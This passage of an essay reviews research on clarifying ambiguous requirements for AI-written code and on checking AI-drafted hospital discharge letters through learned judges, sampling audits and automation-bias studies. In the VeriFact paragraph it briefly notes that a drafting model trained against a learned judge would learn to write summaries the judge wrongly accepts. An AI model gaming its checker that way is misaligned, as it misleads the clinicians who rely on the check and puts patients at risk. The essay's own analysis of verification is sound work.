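One task shows why writing the expected output was harder than judging a proposed one. The program had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from a sorted list, and the example list was 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone shown the correct answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to write the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard every correct program.

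TiCoder was also tested on two collections of small Python problems, with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one of them, GPT-4-32k's first suggestion was right 67 per cent of the time without questions, 82 per cent after one and 84 per cent after five. Real users make mistakes, so the last two figures are upper limits.

A system like TiCoder asks about disagreements between candidate programs, so it works only if they disagree. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that they often don't. One problem asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, but the intended answer was the largest whole number. On versions of such problems with unclear, missing or contradictory requirements, all ten programs behaved alike and were wrong for 23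 to 55 per cent of the problems, depending on the model and the kind of flaw.

They also simulated a conversation in which the model asked questions whenever its programs gave different results. GPT-4.1-mini's success on the ambiguous problems rose from 36 to 51 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when it had the original descriptions. However, a program counted as wrong if it failed the hidden tests, and when a request really allows two readings, neither is wrong until the user chooses one.

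Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, gets around this by deliberately creating the disagreement. A model lists the questions a request leaves open, such as what to do with a negative radius. For each question, it writes two programs meant to differ only on that point, and the system looks for an input for which their results differ. The user picks one result, and the system keeps the example as both an instruction and a test.

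Mitsui tried this on 40 small tasks, each with one open question planted in it. For 92.5 per cent of the tasks, the system found an input that separated the two readings. The recorded example captured the intended choice for 85 per cent of the tasks with one model and 90 per cent with another. When models wrote tests for the same tasks in the ordinary way, 42.7 per cent of 600 sets of tests had no test that separated the two readings, so a program could pass them under either one.

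When the instructions included a recorded example, the programs that models wrote gave the chosen result on that input in all 210 trials. On other inputs, a written sentence that made clear which cases it covered worked as well as the example. The failures came from sentences that didn't make clear which cases they covered, so the model had to decide. An example has the same weakness, because someone still has to decide which other cases are like it, as Collins's number series showed.

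Yes-or-no questions can replace examples in larger projects. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that asks design questions, such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?", and turns each answer into tests. Fourteen programmers added features to a conference website, once with this assistant and once with Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent. They made about three times as many decisions with the assistant that asked questions. When they later described from memory how their program behaved, 4.7 per cent of the rules they described contradicted the code after using this assistant, compared with 12.1 per cent after using Claude Code. One participant was sure that outsiders could see nothing, but they could open every paper.

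They rated the list of decisions 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the tests 3.3. People seem to prefer checking a question in English to checking its formal version, which is a problem if only the formal version is binding.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used a similar method with formulas. They had a language model turn each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into a formula five times. A solver, which searches for values that satisfy formulas, then looked for cases where the versions disagreed. For a requirement about a fluid temperature between 33 and 40 degrees, it returned 33 and 40 because some versions included the end points and others did not. Twelve requirements produced more than one formula. The model reworded all twelve until its formulas agreed, but this only shows that the new wording is clear. The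 wording may still be wrong, so Hall and Eiers leave the final check to the user.

For Mrs Reid's letter, the system could show her doctor two drafts that differ only in whether they mention the shadow. The doctor's choice settles what her letter says, and it may bring out a requirement nobody had mentioned, such as "tell patients about any finding that will bring them back to hospital". The hospital can then write that requirement down and check other letters against it. But a computer can't rerun the example as a test, as it can with a program, because two good letters rarely have the same words. Someone has to judge whether the next letter explains the finding clearly enough to its patient. The doctors' choices may also change as they see more drafts.

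### Judging the rest and auditing a sample

A clinician or a trained model has to judge every letter on what the written criteria leave out, and an audit is needed to find out how often that judge misses faults.

*VeriFact* (2025) describes a learned judge that splits a hospital summary into separate claims and looks for evidence of each in the patient's record. On summaries written by a model, its best agreement with clinicians was 88.8 per cent for single claims and 92.7 per cent for whole sentences. But the judge checks only what the summary contains, so a letter that left out Mrs Reid's shadow would pass. Training a drafting model to satisfy such a judge would make the judge less reliable, because the model would learn to write summaries that the judge wrongly accepts.

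An audit puts a number on the faults that remain. Suppose a fraction p of all letters has a fault and auditors read n letters chosen at random. The chance that none of them has a fault is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5 per cent, a clean sample would be a surprising result, so a clean sample lets the hospital rule out a fault rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

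(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. If the auditors find no faults in 3,000 letters, the upper limit on the fault rate is 0.1 per cent; if they find one, it rises to about 0.16 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a particular operation.

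A rate below 0.1 per cent may still be too high. A hospital that sends 50,000 letters a year could send up to 50 faulty ones.

Current drafts would not pass such an audit. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight Dutch clinicians compared 292 pairs of letters without knowing which ones a model had written. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's letter in 95.5 per cent of cases and the model's in 85.3 per cent, and they rejected 9 of the model's letters. At that rate, they would reject about 90 of 3,000. UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries* reports a better result from Stony Brook University, where reviewers preferred the model's version for 95 per cent of 60 long hospital stays. But that figure doesn't show how often the letters had faults, and the reviewers found errors in both kinds.

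The bound is more useful for rare and serious faults. In the Stanford pilot, the doctors thought one of the 100 drafts was likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided it posed no risk. If the drafts were a random sample, the hospital could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of all drafts would cause such harm.

All of this assumes that the auditors recognise a fault when they see one. If they notice only a share s of the faults, a clean sample of n letters gives an upper limit on the fault rate of 3/(n × s). If they notice half, 3,000 clean letters give a limit of 0.2 per cent. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of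 AI-written instructions for patients, gives no error rates because errors are difficult to label reliably. Where good doctors disagree about what Mrs Reid should hear, the audit measures only the opinions of the doctors who carried it out.

A hospital can estimate s by adding letters with known faults to the sample and counting how many the auditors catch, but this only tests for kinds of faults that people have already thought of.

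The bound also assumes that future letters will resemble the ones in the sample. If the hospital switches to a new model or starts using the tool on the children's ward, the auditors have to start again. In a simulation that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that speed, 3,000 letters would take 225 hours.

### Which response suits which kind of knowledge?

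| Response | Example for the letter | Assurance | Collins's kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a partial specification | No listed allergy, and total doses within limits | Every letter, if the record and tables are right, but nothing about the other requirements | Relational, once someone has noticed the requirement. Somatic, where science has provided a measurement or a formula |
| Narrow the setting | Standard letters after routine cataract operations | The whole letter, but only for patients who fit | Collective, by fixing one standard for one group until someone revises it |
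| Ask about examples | Two drafts, with and without the shadow | The chosen examples, with no guarantee for new cases | Mainly relational, because an example prompts people to say what they had taken for granted |
| Leave it to judges and audit a sample | Doctors read 3,000 random letters | A limit on the average fault rate, for faults the auditors recognise and letters like those in the sample | Collective, if the judges belong to the society whose standard it is. Somatic, if a learned judge copies a skill such as reading scans |

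In practice a hospital would combine them. The nurse who can see that Mrs Reid isn't yet fit to manage alone is probably using somatic knowledge. The hospital can replace some of that knowledge with measurements, such as her blood oxygen level, and write a rule about them. Judging whether her letter is kind enough takes collective knowledge, so it has to be done by people who share her idea of kindness.

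### Does proving one part make people trust the rest?

A proof about the medicines could make the letters worse. A doctor who sees a tick beside the medicines in every letter may review the rest less carefully, even though the proof doesn't cover it.

The best evidence for this worry comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. A drafting tool whose doses are always right would presumably build trust in the same way. But the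 radiologists had advice, not a proof, and the share of wrong suggestions was high, so the effect on letters could be much smaller.

People also overrate specifications. Lahiri describes a formal specification for finding the shared elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list would always satisfy it, as with the first attempt at specifying sorting.

The hospital could leave out the tick and let the program block bad doses silently, but after a few months the doctors would notice that the doses were never wrong. The hospital might do better to mark the parts that no program has checked, and to show the doctor the model's draft only after the doctor has said what Mrs Reid most needs to know.

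The hospital should test such remedies rather than rely on doctors' impressions. At Stanford, nearly a third of doctors thought the tool saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, but the average saving was 2.9 minutes. A better test would be to plant errors in the summaries, show the tick to only some reviewers, and compare how many errors each group catches.

The program could make the letters safer or less safe. Suppose that in 10,000 letters it stops 40 dangerous doses that the reviewers would have missed, and that the drafts contain 200 serious omissions, of which reviewers normally catch 80 per cent. If the tick lowers that rate to 70 per cent, 20 more omissions get through and the program is still worth having. If it lowers the rate to 50 per cent, 60 more get through and the letters are less safe overall, even though what the program proved about them is true.
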